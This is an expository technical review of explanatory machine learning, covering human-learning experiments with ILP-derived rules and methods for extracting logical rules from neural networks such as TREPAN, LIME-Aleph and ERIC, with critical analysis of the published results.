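In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A *weak* learner improves its predictions with more data. A *strong* learner also expresses in symbols what it has learned. An *ultra-strong* learner can also teach this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

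In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues report the first experimental demonstration of the third standard. They tested 43 cognitive science students with a good background in Prolog, and disguised the "grandparent" problem as invented chemistry so that the students could not rely on what they knew about families. Metagol, an ILP system, learned the rules from a few examples.

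One group of 22 students first tried to find the rules from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 after. A second group of 21, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not significant, so practice with the problem probably does not explain most of the improvement.

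The size of the gain is harder to judge because the test offered "don't know" as an answer. Someone who guessed at every question would have averaged about 3, but many students in the first group probably chose "don't know" before they saw the rules, which put their starting score below that.

The experiment also differs from explaining a network. Metagol's rules were the correct solution, and students only had to apply them. A surrogate rule describes a network that may be wrong, and covers only a neighbourhood whose limits the reader cannot see. In the corresponding experiment, chemists would predict the network's output for new compounds, with and without the rule.

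### When explanations do harm

Correct rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, in which players win by occupying three territories that are all on one island or all have the same resource. An ILP system learned a strategy for the game, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures.

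They had already tested university students, school pupils and online workers on ordinary noughts and crosses in three trials, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

The researchers recruited 90 online workers for the disguised game. The main comparison covered 58 of them with middling scores before training. Half of these saw explanations, and the other half saw only the correct moves.

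| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| win in one move | no significant difference |
| win in two moves | better than learning without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| win in three moves | performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The rule for winning in two moves is short: the player makes a move that leaves them with two open pairs and their opponent with none. The rule for winning in three takes seven clauses to write in full.

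Ai and colleagues explain the results with a *cognitive window*. An explanation harms people if it is too complex to learn, and it fails to help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that online workers could learn about two clauses and students about four. These estimates come from the same experiment as the results they explain, so they need to be tested on new people. A separate trial with university students had only two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to settle anything.

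Most of the local rules for deep relational machines have one to four conditions. But a single condition can combine three laboratory results, so counting conditions may underestimate the effort of using a rule.

The order of teaching matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood some concepts better if they learned a simpler one first, and that explanations of the first concept could improve their understanding of the next. An explanation system that produces a separate rule for each prediction doesn't present concepts in such an order.

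### Explanations written by language models

Experts had to write templates or adjust the wording by hand for most of the explanations in these trials. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. An ILP system learned how to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Several language models then translated its programs into plain English, and other models scored the translations. Human experts made the final selection.

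The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones written by experts. All trained on circuits and then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The researchers scored them on how much information their chosen test would provide.

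The kind of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three areas (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, however, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given the language models' explanations or none. This was an exploratory analysis of one of several subgroups, so the result justifies another trial but doesn't establish that the experts' explanations help.

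The scoring models had rated the automated explanations above hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. The models' ratings therefore predicted poorly what people would learn. The trial used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are now well out of date. Newer models might write better explanations, but only another trial with people could show whether they do.

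### Explanations in both directions

An expert who ranks predicates gives the machine information once, before it produces any explanations. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) argues that useful collaboration needs more than this, because the person and the machine must each be able to understand information from the other. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) turns the idea into a protocol. The two sides take turns to send a prediction and an explanation, each with one of four tags:

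- *Ratify*: the sender agrees with the other side's prediction and explanation.
- *Revise*: the sender disagrees with at least one of them and changes its own answer.
- *Refute*: the sender disagrees with at least one of them and keeps its own answer.
- *Reject*: the sender disagrees with both, after a minimum number of messages.

A session is *intelligible* for one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is *two-way intelligible* if this holds for both sides. It is *strongly* intelligible for a side that only ratifies or revises, and *ultra-strongly* intelligible if that side also revises at least once.

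Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, including Srinivasan, tried the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024). In one task the model diagnosed X-rays, and a database of human reports stood in for the radiologist. In another it suggested to two human chemists how to synthesise drug molecules. Each row of the table covers 20 sessions, and the X-ray figures are medians over five runs.

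| Human side | Two-way intelligible | Strong for the human side | Ultra-strong for the human side | Ultra-strong for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray database | 19 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Chemist 1 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Chemist 2 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 11 |

The database's zero was inevitable because a fixed database cannot revise its answers. The chemists' zeros are more informative, since they mean that in 40 sessions neither chemist changed an answer without also refuting or rejecting something the model had proposed.

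The tags record agreement, a much weaker test than the one Muggleton and colleagues used. If a chemist ratified every message without reading it, every session would count as strongly intelligible. A model that revises its answer may have learned something or may just be deferring to the chemist. In the controlled experiments, the model revised its answer only if this raised its accuracy on validation data, and Mestha and colleagues found that its performance on test data improved over longer exchanges. They did not measure whether the chemists improved, because it is hard to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise.

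## One set of rules for a whole network

The local rules of Srinivasan and colleagues each explain one prediction and apply to a small neighbourhood. A *global surrogate* is a single set of rules, or a single decision tree, that imitates the network on every input. It can classify new compounds by itself, so one can use held-out examples to measure its fidelity to the network and the accuracy lost by replacing the network with it.

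### Reading the weights or querying the network

*The Need for Knowledge Extraction* (Percy, Garcez and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two approaches. *Decompositional* extraction derives rules from the network's weights and units. *Pedagogical* extraction treats the network as a black box, feeds it inputs and learns rules from the outputs.

Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, developed a method of the first kind called validity interval analysis. It starts from a proposed rule and passes it through the network as ranges of values. Suppose a very small network predicts East whenever

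2·F2 − 3·F4 + 0.5·F1 − 1 > 0

and the proposed rule is "East if F2 is true and F4 is false". Setting F2 to 1 and F4 to 0 leaves F1 free to vary between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 1 and 1.5. It is always positive, and the rule therefore holds for every input that meets its conditions. In a network with several layers, the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the values the units can really take, so the method may fail to confirm a rule that is true.

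Checking a rule is also easier than finding a good one. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, point out that Thrun had no search procedure for finding concise sets of rules. Several other methods assumed that each hidden unit was roughly either on or off, and they tended to produce far too many rules to understand. That assumption suits deep relational machines badly because their rectified linear units can output any non-negative number.

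### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It produces a decision tree. Each internal node tests an example and sends it down one of two branches, and each leaf assigns a class. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of the tree because every test divides the examples further. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to label them.

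Its nodes use *M-of-N* tests, which an example passes if at least M of N listed conditions hold. For instance, 2-of-{short car, closed car, triangular load} means "short and closed, or short and triangular, or closed and triangular". These tests suit neural networks because a unit adds up weighted inputs. If the weights are about equal, the unit becomes active when enough inputs are true, no matter which ones.

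TREPAN works as follows:

1. Replace the true label of every training example with the network's prediction.
2. Choose the node to expand next. This is the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of all examples that arrive at n.
3. Generate examples that satisfy every test on the path to that node, and label them with the network, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
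4. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to enlarge it into an M-of-N test. One move adds a condition and leaves M alone, so 2-of-{a, b, c} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c, d}. The other also raises M by one, which gives 3-of-{a, b, c, d}.
5. Make a branch end in a leaf if, with high confidence, at least 95% of the examples that reach it have the same predicted class.
6. Stop when no node is left to expand or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

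The formula in step 2 gives the highest score to the node where the tree disagrees with the network most often. A node that receives 40% of the examples and has a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of the examples and has a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

TREPAN generates an example by drawing each feature separately, according to its frequency in the training data. Like LIME's random changes, this can produce impossible combinations of relational features. If 80% of compounds have a ring and 50% have a six-membered ring, separate draws will give 10% of the vectors a six-membered ring but no ring. With 50 unrelated pairs like this one, only about 0.5% of the vectors (0.9⁵⁰) would describe a possible molecule. The tree would then be fitted mostly to the network's predictions for compounds that can't exist.

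### What the trees kept and what they lost

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets without relational structure: 303 heart patients, 468 DNA sequences that may contain promoters (sites where the reading of a gene starts), 20,000 sequences that may code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress. They used four-fold cross-validation for the protein-coding data and ten-fold for the rest. They also trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, on the true labels. Size is the number of conditions in the tree.

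| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 size | TREPAN size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four, and the difference was significant on all but the promoters. This is surprising because TREPAN doesn't use the true labels after step 1. The network had apparently learned something from the data that C4.5 had not, and TREPAN could recover part of it by generating as many examples as it needed.

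The fidelity figures come from held-out examples, which makes them better evidence than fidelity measured on the neighbours used to choose a local rule. But Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the network. The difference between two classifiers' accuracies is the minimum rate at which they disagree, so the reported accuracies set an upper limit on agreement. On the heart data, the C4.5 trees can have agreed with the network on at most 86.5% of patients, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the other three data sets, the limit is higher than TREPAN's fidelity, so the C4.5 trees might have matched the network as well as TREPAN did, despite being trained without it.

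Counting conditions also makes TREPAN's trees look a little simpler than they are. A 2-of-4 test counts as four conditions, but writing it out in full takes six pairs of conditions.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) introduces HERETIC, which combines the decompositional and pedagogical approaches, and compares it with TREPAN on seven data sets. TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 89% to 99%, and HERETIC's was higher on all seven. C4.5 was usually only slightly less accurate than the network, so the paper concludes that it may often be easier to learn a tree directly from the data. That is good advice for someone who wants a readable predictor, but a tree learned this way doesn't explain a network already in use.

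Percy and colleagues had a practical reason to want an explanation, since they studied online gamblers who ask an operator to block their accounts, which can be a sign of harmful gambling. Their data covered 176 people who had done this for at least six months and 669 who had not. Their network had 33 inputs and 17 hidden units. They changed TREPAN to prefer tests with a small M, which are easier to read. In ten-fold cross-validation, the network was 80% accurate, while the tree was about 79% accurate and had a fidelity of 87%.

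The tree and the network disagreed about 13% of the gamblers, although the tree's accuracy was only one percentage point lower. Since there are two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right about roughly 7% of the gamblers and the tree alone about 6%. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's decisions would give a rule for the opposite decision in about one case out of eight.

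The accuracy figures depend on how Percy and colleagues balanced their data, by generating artificial self-excluders until the two groups were about equal. In the original sample, predicting that nobody would self-exclude would have been right 79% of the time, the same as the tree's accuracy.

### From extracted conditions back to relations

TREPAN needs a fixed list of inputs, which propositionalisation provides. But each input in the original CILP++ is a single condition such as `wife(C, B)`, which means little without the other conditions that share its variables. A tree can put those conditions on different branches. An M-of-N test is worse, because it can count both `mother(A, C)` and `wife(C, B)` as true even when C is a different person in each.

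França, Garcez and Zaverucha (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Extraction from Attribute-Value Learners*, met this problem when they trained RIPPER, a program that learns rules from tables, on inputs of this kind. They give this as a possible result:

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, D), not dad(E, F)`

In RIPPER, the last condition means only that one column of the table contains a zero, but in logic it means that nobody is anybody's father, because E and F can be anybody. If the background knowledge contains even one father, the condition is false and the rule never applies.

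Their solution was to look up which people the stray variables had stood for in the training examples and put those names into the rule. A filter then removed conditions that no longer contained any variables. The example became

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), (wife(C, daughter1) ; wife(C, husband2))`

where the semicolon means "or". This rule makes sense, but it refers to two particular people and can't recognise a mother-in-law in another family.

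The table gives ten-fold cross-validated results on the four Alzheimer's data sets. Size is the total number of conditions and conclusions in the rules.

| Data set | Aleph accuracy | RIPPER accuracy | First-order rules, accuracy | Aleph size | First-order rules, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amine | 78.7% | 73.4% | 77.7% | 36.1 | 30.4 |
| Choline | 69.5% | 67.8% | 63.6% | 47.3 | 18.7 |
| Scop | 68.6% | 65.3% | 57.6% | 45.7 | 13.8 |
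| Toxic | 80.5% | 78.4% | 66.5% | 37.9 | 18.0 |

França and colleagues prove a theorem and conclude from it that the first-order rules are consistent with RIPPER's. The theorem covers only the examples that supplied the names, and the filter changes the rules afterwards, so it doesn't guarantee consistency on new drugs. On Toxic, the accuracies of the two rule sets differ by 12 points, so the sets must have disagreed on at least 12% of the test examples. The approach took less than half an hour per data set, far less than Aleph needed.

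The grouped features of semi-propositionalisation avoid this problem, and França and colleagues proposed using TREPAN to extract rules from networks trained on them. A node might then test 1-of-{A is a parent of B's wife, A is the wife of B's brother}. If the leaf below it predicts the relation r, one can replace each feature with its definition and write the branch as two ordinary rules:

`r(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B)`
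`r(A, B) ← wife(A, D), brother(B, D)`

Branches for examples that fail a test need negation as failure, but a condition such as "A is not a parent of B's wife" is at least meaningful.

The three researchers returned to the subject in *Relational Knowledge Extraction from Neural Networks* (2015). Luca and colleagues cite this paper as the way to obtain rules from a CILP++ network, but they did not extract any rules themselves. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) still criticizes CILP++ because its networks cannot be converted directly into logic programs.

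### Training Aleph on the network's predictions

An ILP system can produce relational rules without this detour if it is given the original examples and background knowledge, with the network's predictions as the labels. In *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann (2005) set out to test whether existing ILP programs were suitable for this task.

The five trains show how the labels affect the result. Suppose a network has three inputs: "has a short car", "has a closed car" and "has a car with a triangular load". It predicts East if the first two are both true or if the third is true. It is right about every train except t4, which has a short car and a closed car but is westbound. One can train Aleph on either the true labels or the network's predictions.

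| Labels | Rules for East | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | a car is both short and closed; or a car has a triangular load | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Network's predictions | a car is short; or a car has a triangular load | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The rules in the second row reproduce the network's mistake, as an explanation should. (Aleph could equally have chosen "a car is closed" as the first rule, since it covers the same trains.) The rules agree with the network on all five trains, but they do not describe it correctly, because the network requires a short car *and* a closed one. The rules would classify a new train with a single short, open car as eastbound, while the network would classify it as westbound.

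TREPAN could find it by generating a suitable vector and running the network on it. Aleph can use only the examples it is given. However, the labels now come from the network rather than a laboratory, so they cost almost nothing. A chemist could take thousands of real molecules from a catalogue, label them with the network, and add them to the training set. That would give Aleph much of the benefit of queries without introducing impossible compounds.

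The closest thing to a large test of this idea is a 2022 study by Srinivasan and colleagues, who built global surrogates for graph neural networks. The surrogates' fidelity was usually, but not always, above the majority-class baseline.

Large knowledge bases also have too many possible facts for anyone to query a model about all of them. With 10,000 people and places and 100 relations, for example, there are ten billion. Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) adapted pedagogical extraction to models that predict missing facts in knowledge bases. They extracted weighted definite clauses, so each prediction is a sum of evidence from several rules rather than the consequence of a single one.

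### Size against fidelity

Srinivasan and colleagues say that an exact translation of a whole network into rules may be as hard to read as the network, while an approximate one may miss important parts of its behaviour. This is one of their reasons for explaining predictions one at a time.

An exact translation into rules always exists if each input is either true or false. One can list every combination of input values and write a rule for each one that the network puts in the class. For a network with 200 inputs, as on DssTox, the list has 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. Many of the rules are redundant, and *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* notes that, under certain weak conditions, a unique smallest set of definite clauses matches the network perfectly.

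Even the smallest set of rules that exactly matches a network can be enormous. For example, if a network predicts "toxic" when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true, each rule needs at least ten conditions and every selection of ten needs its own rule, for a total of 184,756 rules. A single 10-of-20 test expresses the same condition in one line. Definite clauses are poorly suited to counting, so whether an exact translation is readable depends partly on the language of the rules.

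Background knowledge can shorten an exact translation too. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" if at least two of these features are true: F1, "has a ring"; F2, "has a six-membered ring"; and F3, "has a nitro group". Without background knowledge, the smallest set has three rules with two conditions each:

`mutagenic(X) ← F1(X), F2(X)`
`mutagenic(X) ← F1(X), F3(X)`
`mutagenic(X) ← F2(X), F3(X)`

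But any molecule with a six-membered ring has a ring. F2 therefore brings F1 with it, and two rules are enough:

`mutagenic(X) ← F2(X)`
`mutagenic(X) ← F1(X), F3(X)`

These agree with the network on every molecule that can exist, but the smallest set may no longer be unique. For example, if two features are always true of the same molecules, either can replace the other. In the paper, background knowledge often allows simpler rules without any loss of fidelity. This is encouraging for deep relational machines, whose inputs have logical definitions and overlap heavily, although going from three features to 7,100 is a large step.

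Odense and Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched networks layer by layer for the M-of-N rules that best balanced complexity and error. The final layer was often easy to describe, and rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units could match it more than 99% of the time. In the internal layers, they often found no rules that were both simple and accurate enough. They suggest that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic.

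This supports the first half of the dilemma for decompositional methods. Even the good result for the final layer is only a partial explanation, because a reader can't understand a rule about three hidden units without knowing what those units detect. The evidence against pedagogical methods is weaker, because they skip the internal layers, and a network could compute something simple overall even if nobody can describe its hidden units.

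Craven and Shavlik's results allow a rough test of the second half of the dilemma. We use a network because it predicts better than a simple model, so the test is how much of the network's lead over C4.5 the extracted tree kept.

| Data set | Network's lead over C4.5 | TREPAN's lead over C4.5 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13.5 points | 10.8 points | 80% |
| Promoters | 6.2 points | 3.2 points | 52% |
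| Protein coding | 3.8 points | 1.1 points | 29% |
| Voting | 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 53% |

On the protein-coding data, the tree agreed with the network on 92.4% of examples but lost most of the network's advantage. The limit of 15 internal nodes may be responsible, since Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that some networks need very large trees to reach high fidelity. Raising the limit would make the tree harder to read, which is the first half of the dilemma.

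The largest of those networks had 64 inputs. Ten years of work on CILP++ has produced much bigger ones. In the experiments of Luca and colleagues, networks trained on all the examples had from 47 inputs on IMDB to 4,731 on NELL Sports. TREPAN would have about 19,000 candidates to try on NELL Sports at each step in enlarging an M-of-N test, which a modern computer can manage. The main obstacle is that so many features overlap. Many different trees would fit the network about equally well, and which one a reader sees could depend on small chance differences in the generated examples.

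TREPAN's trees have 21 to 36 conditions on average, which makes them much longer than the local rules for deep relational machines, but each tree gives an answer for every input.

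## Relational rules for image and graph networks

The inputs of a deep relational machine have logical definitions, so a rule can use them directly as conditions. Most networks take inputs without such definitions. A photograph classifier, for example, takes the colour values of pixels, and no individual pixel represents "window" or "left of". A rule about windows therefore requires first linking the predicate "window" to patches of the image or to units inside the network that respond to windows.

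This step, called *grounding* the predicates, adds a new source of error. A rule can match all of a network's predictions and still mislead readers if, for example, the units labelled "window" respond to something else.

### Swapping patches of an image

LIME explains an image classifier by highlighting the patches that matter most, but highlighting cannot express a relation. Suppose a house has three windows side by side and a tower has three windows one above the other. Highlighting the windows gives the same explanation for both. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, therefore combined LIME with Aleph. They defined the visual concepts by hand. A sequel, *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* by Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), extracts them automatically:

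1. Divide the image into square patches and use LIME to find the k patches that count most towards the predicted class.
2. Record the colour of each chosen patch and the spatial relations between each pair, such as `left_of` and `on`.
3. For each relation, swap the two patches in the image, update every relation that the swap affects, and run the network on the result.
4. Label the altered image positive if the network's score for the class reaches a threshold, and negative otherwise.
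5. Give Aleph the original image and all the altered ones as examples.

LIME switches patches off, which shows whether the network needs them. Swapping them shows whether their arrangement matters.

Rabold and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of coloured squares on an 8 × 8 grid. They trained a small network to recognise images with a green square to the left of a blue one, and it was 93.5% accurate on validation images. To explain one positive image, LIME-Aleph made three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the intended rule, that a green square is left of a blue square, and it fitted all seven examples.

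The second concept was harder. A "tower" has a blue square at the bottom, with a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. The network was 98.7% accurate. With three patches, LIME-Aleph produced five positive and six negative examples, and Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be on top of something. This rule classified nine of the eleven examples correctly (81.8%).

These eleven examples probably contain only four different images. Two squares that touch vertically have four relations (`on`, `under`, `top_of` and `bottom_of`), so the method makes the same swap four times. The top and bottom squares of the tower have two relations, which gives two more copies. The published counts fit exactly if the original tower was blue, cyan and green from the bottom up:

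| Squares, bottom to top | Copies | Tower? | "Cyan is on something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green (original) | 1 | yes | true |
| blue, green, cyan | 4 | yes | true |
| cyan, blue, green | 4 | no | false |
| green, cyan, blue | 2 | no | true |

The rule is wrong only about the last line. Every arrangement is still a stack of three squares, so Aleph had no evidence that the squares must touch. When Rabold and colleagues added a fourth patch from the background, the rule became "a cyan square is above a blue one", which they also considered too general.

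The researchers knew how many squares mattered and chose k accordingly, but this number would be difficult to determine for a photograph. Real objects also have irregular outlines, so swapping two of them would leave holes and overlaps. The resulting image might be so unlike the training data that the network's output would be of little use in explaining how it handles ordinary images.

### Concepts inside the network

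A *convolutional network* applies small filters, called kernels, across an image. Each kernel produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, looked in these maps for the predicates to use in their rules. Their method gives one set of rules for the whole network, whereas LIME-Aleph explains one image at a time.

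Three well-known networks were trained on about 18,000 artificial images of faces. The eyes, nose and mouth were in the right places in half the images and mixed up in the other half. All three were more than 99% accurate on 1,998 test images.

To ground the predicates "eye", "nose" and "mouth", Rabold and colleagues trained a simple linear detector for each one. It used the kernel responses of a single layer to predict which parts of the image showed the feature. They took the centre of the largest detected region as the feature's position (or the two largest regions, for eyes), then calculated which features were above or to the left of others. Aleph received 100 images described in this way, with the network's predictions as labels. For the network VGG16 it found

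`face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)`

The image is a face if the nose is above the mouth and something else is above the nose. This rule is enough to identify a face if the mixed-up faces only rearrange four parts among the same four places. The nose must then be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, leaving the two upper places for the eyes.

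The rules agreed with the networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of the test images. However, each network was more than 99% accurate, so a rule that classified every image correctly would also have agreed with it on more than 99% of them. A person who knew how the images were made could have written such a rule without running a network. The result shows that relational rules can describe these predictions, but it is weak evidence that the networks rely on the same relations.

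The detectors were imprecise. Rabold and colleagues scored them by dividing the overlap between the detected region and the true one by the total area the two covered, so a perfect detector would score 1. The nose detector for the network AlexNet scored 0.23. This did little harm because a rough centre is enough to tell whether a nose is above a mouth, but a predicate such as "the eye is wide open" would need much more precise detection.

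Imprecise detectors can also make it harder to compare networks. AlexNet's rule requires some part to be above both the nose and the mouth and to the left of the nose, but it does not require the nose to be above the mouth. This could be because AlexNet uses different relations from VGG16, or only because its detectors placed the features differently.

CoReX, the method in *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), continues this approach. It identifies concepts in a network's intermediate layers, measures their relevance to the prediction, and uses ILP to learn relations between them. The evaluation measures fidelity and also ablates concepts, suppressing them inside the network to see whether the prediction changes. Ablation gives more direct evidence than fidelity that the network uses a concept. The paper also calls for more data sets in which the class depends on how concepts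 are related, not just on which ones are present.

These methods explain a network that is already trained, whereas *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) is about learning first-order rules from images.

### Kernels as conditions

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses the kernels themselves as conditions, without the detectors. It adds up the strengths of a kernel's responses across the image and treats the kernel as true if the total exceeds the kernel's average total over the training images, and as false otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from these true-or-false values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. Unlike definite clauses, the rules can require a kernel to be false.

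The researchers chose five kinds of road scene and trained a separate VGG16 network for each of the ten possible sets of three. They extracted rules from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 kernels. The table shows accuracy on test images for three of the sets and the average for all ten.

| Scenes | Network | Rules | Number of rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
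| desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |
| average of ten sets | 87.9% | 78.3% | 33 | 178 |

The average loss was 9.5 points, but losses ranged from almost nothing to 21 points. In the worst case, the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 21% of the images. The average loss was larger on the training images, about 17 points, so ERIC may have discarded some detail the network had memorised that did not help it with new images.

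ERIC can also chain rules across several layers. One set of rules uses the kernels in layer 12 to predict which kernels in layer 13 are true, another uses layer 11 to predict layer 12, and so on. Each step replaces a range of strengths with true or false, and any mistakes carry over into the next step. Townsend and colleagues extended the chain from layer 13 back to layer 8. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially.

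The rules refer to kernels by codes such as LW and SG. Townsend and colleagues labelled each kernel by eye, after looking at the ten training images that activated it most strongly. With these labels, one rule became "if there is a crowd and no grass, the scene is a street". This rule helped explain why the network had misclassified a picture of a forest road as a street, since the picture contained people and no grass.

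Some labels were less certain. The researchers labelled one kernel "grey" because several of its images had large grey areas, and used "TreesMisc" for another whose images had no obvious common feature. Changing a label does not change which images a rule covers, so neither accuracy nor fidelity can reveal a wrong label. ERIC's rules also cannot express relations between objects. For example, a rule can require both "crowd" and "grass" to be true of an image, but it cannot require the crowd to be on the grass.

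### Building a network from simple features

*Compositional relational machines* avoid the labelling problem because every unit has a logical definition before training begins. Srinivasan and colleagues introduced them in a 2022 paper on composing relational features.

The starting point is a *simple* feature. A feature's conditions form a graph, with an arrow from each condition that introduces a variable to every condition that uses it. The feature is simple if exactly one condition has no outgoing arrow. "Has a short car" is simple because `has_car(T, C)` leads only to `short(C)`, which has no outgoing arrow. "Has a car that is both short and closed" is not simple because `has_car(T, C)` leads to both `short(C)` and `closed(C)`, and neither has an outgoing arrow.

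Two operations build more complex features:

- ρ₂ combines the conditions of two features, keeping their variables separate.
- ρ₁ adds the condition that two variables of the same type refer to the same object.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, given the necessary simple features, these operations can produce an equivalent of any feature that the mode declarations permit. They also prove that one can always apply ρ₂ first and ρ₁ afterwards. The operation ρ₁ is necessary to distinguish train t1, which has a short, closed car, from t4, which has one short car and another that is closed.

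| Unit | Feature | How it is built | t1 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has a short car C | given | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | has a closed car D | given | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | has a short car C and a closed car D | ρ₂ on units 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | the same, with C = D | ρ₁ on unit 3 | 1 | 0 |

Hidden units in a deep relational machine cannot take this last step, because they have no logical definitions.

The construction also determines the connections. Unit 3 receives input from units 1 and 2, and unit 4 receives input from unit 3. For an example x, the output of a unit i after the first layer is

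hᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) · g(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ hⱼ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is 1 if the unit's feature is true of x and 0 otherwise, the wⱼᵢ are weights learned in training, and g is an activation function such as the rectified linear unit. When its feature is false, a unit outputs zero whatever the weights are, as unit 4 does for t4.

There are usually too many possible combinations to include all of them, so Srinivasan and colleagues randomly sample combinations up to three layers deep. The sample may lack an important combination, as with the random features of a deep relational machine.

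The explanation of a prediction comes from tracing the connections of the output unit with the largest value back to the simple features. For t1, the explanation is a tree with "has a car that is both short and closed" at the top and "has a short car" and "has a closed car" at the bottom. Each step towards the top only adds conditions, so if the top feature is true of an example, every other feature in the tree is true of it as well.

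A compositional relational machine can make predictions itself or act as a surrogate for another network. As a surrogate, it trains on the other network's predictions and offers an explanation only when the two agree. Its fidelity averaged 0.81 on the ten cancer-screening data sets, so about one compound in five would get no explanation. When Srinivasan and colleagues used groups of three machines to predict the true labels, average accuracy was 65%, compared with 70% for both the graph neural network they had been trying to explain and a deep relational machine with 500 features.

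### Testing against known answers

Measuring fidelity may not reveal that a correct prediction was made for the wrong reason. An experimenter who knows the correct reasons in advance can check the explanation against them. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with trains and chess positions whose labels came from known rules.

For the trains, they generated 1,000 examples and used 300 for testing. The surrogate reproduced every label, and all its explanations met their definition of acceptable. Picking at random from the true features of the output units scored 0.4.

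The explanatory fidelity of 0.9 on chess probably overstates how good the explanations were. The acceptable explanations are all reasons for a position to be illegal, and a legal position counts as correctly explained if its tree contains none of them. A tree contains only features that are true of the position, and a reason for illegality is almost never true of a legal one. Legal positions, which make up about 67% of the data, are therefore almost always counted as correctly explained.

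If x is the share of illegal positions with an acceptable explanation, then

0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × x ≈ 0.9

so x is about 0.7. Because the published score is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.85. The surrogate therefore gave an unacceptable reason for perhaps three illegal positions in ten, while classifying all of them correctly. Without the known rules, the perfect predictions would have hidden this.

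Testing against known rules also has a limitation, because the labels in these tests came directly from the rules rather than from a trained neural network. The tests show how well the surrogate recovers rules that produced the labels, but a network may not follow any short rule. A harder test would train a network on such data, change its inputs to confirm which relations it depends on, and then compare the explanation with those relations.

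### Masks for graph networks

Unlike pixels, the inputs to a graph neural network that classifies molecules have some chemical meaning, but a prediction may depend on a ring or functional group that no single input represents.

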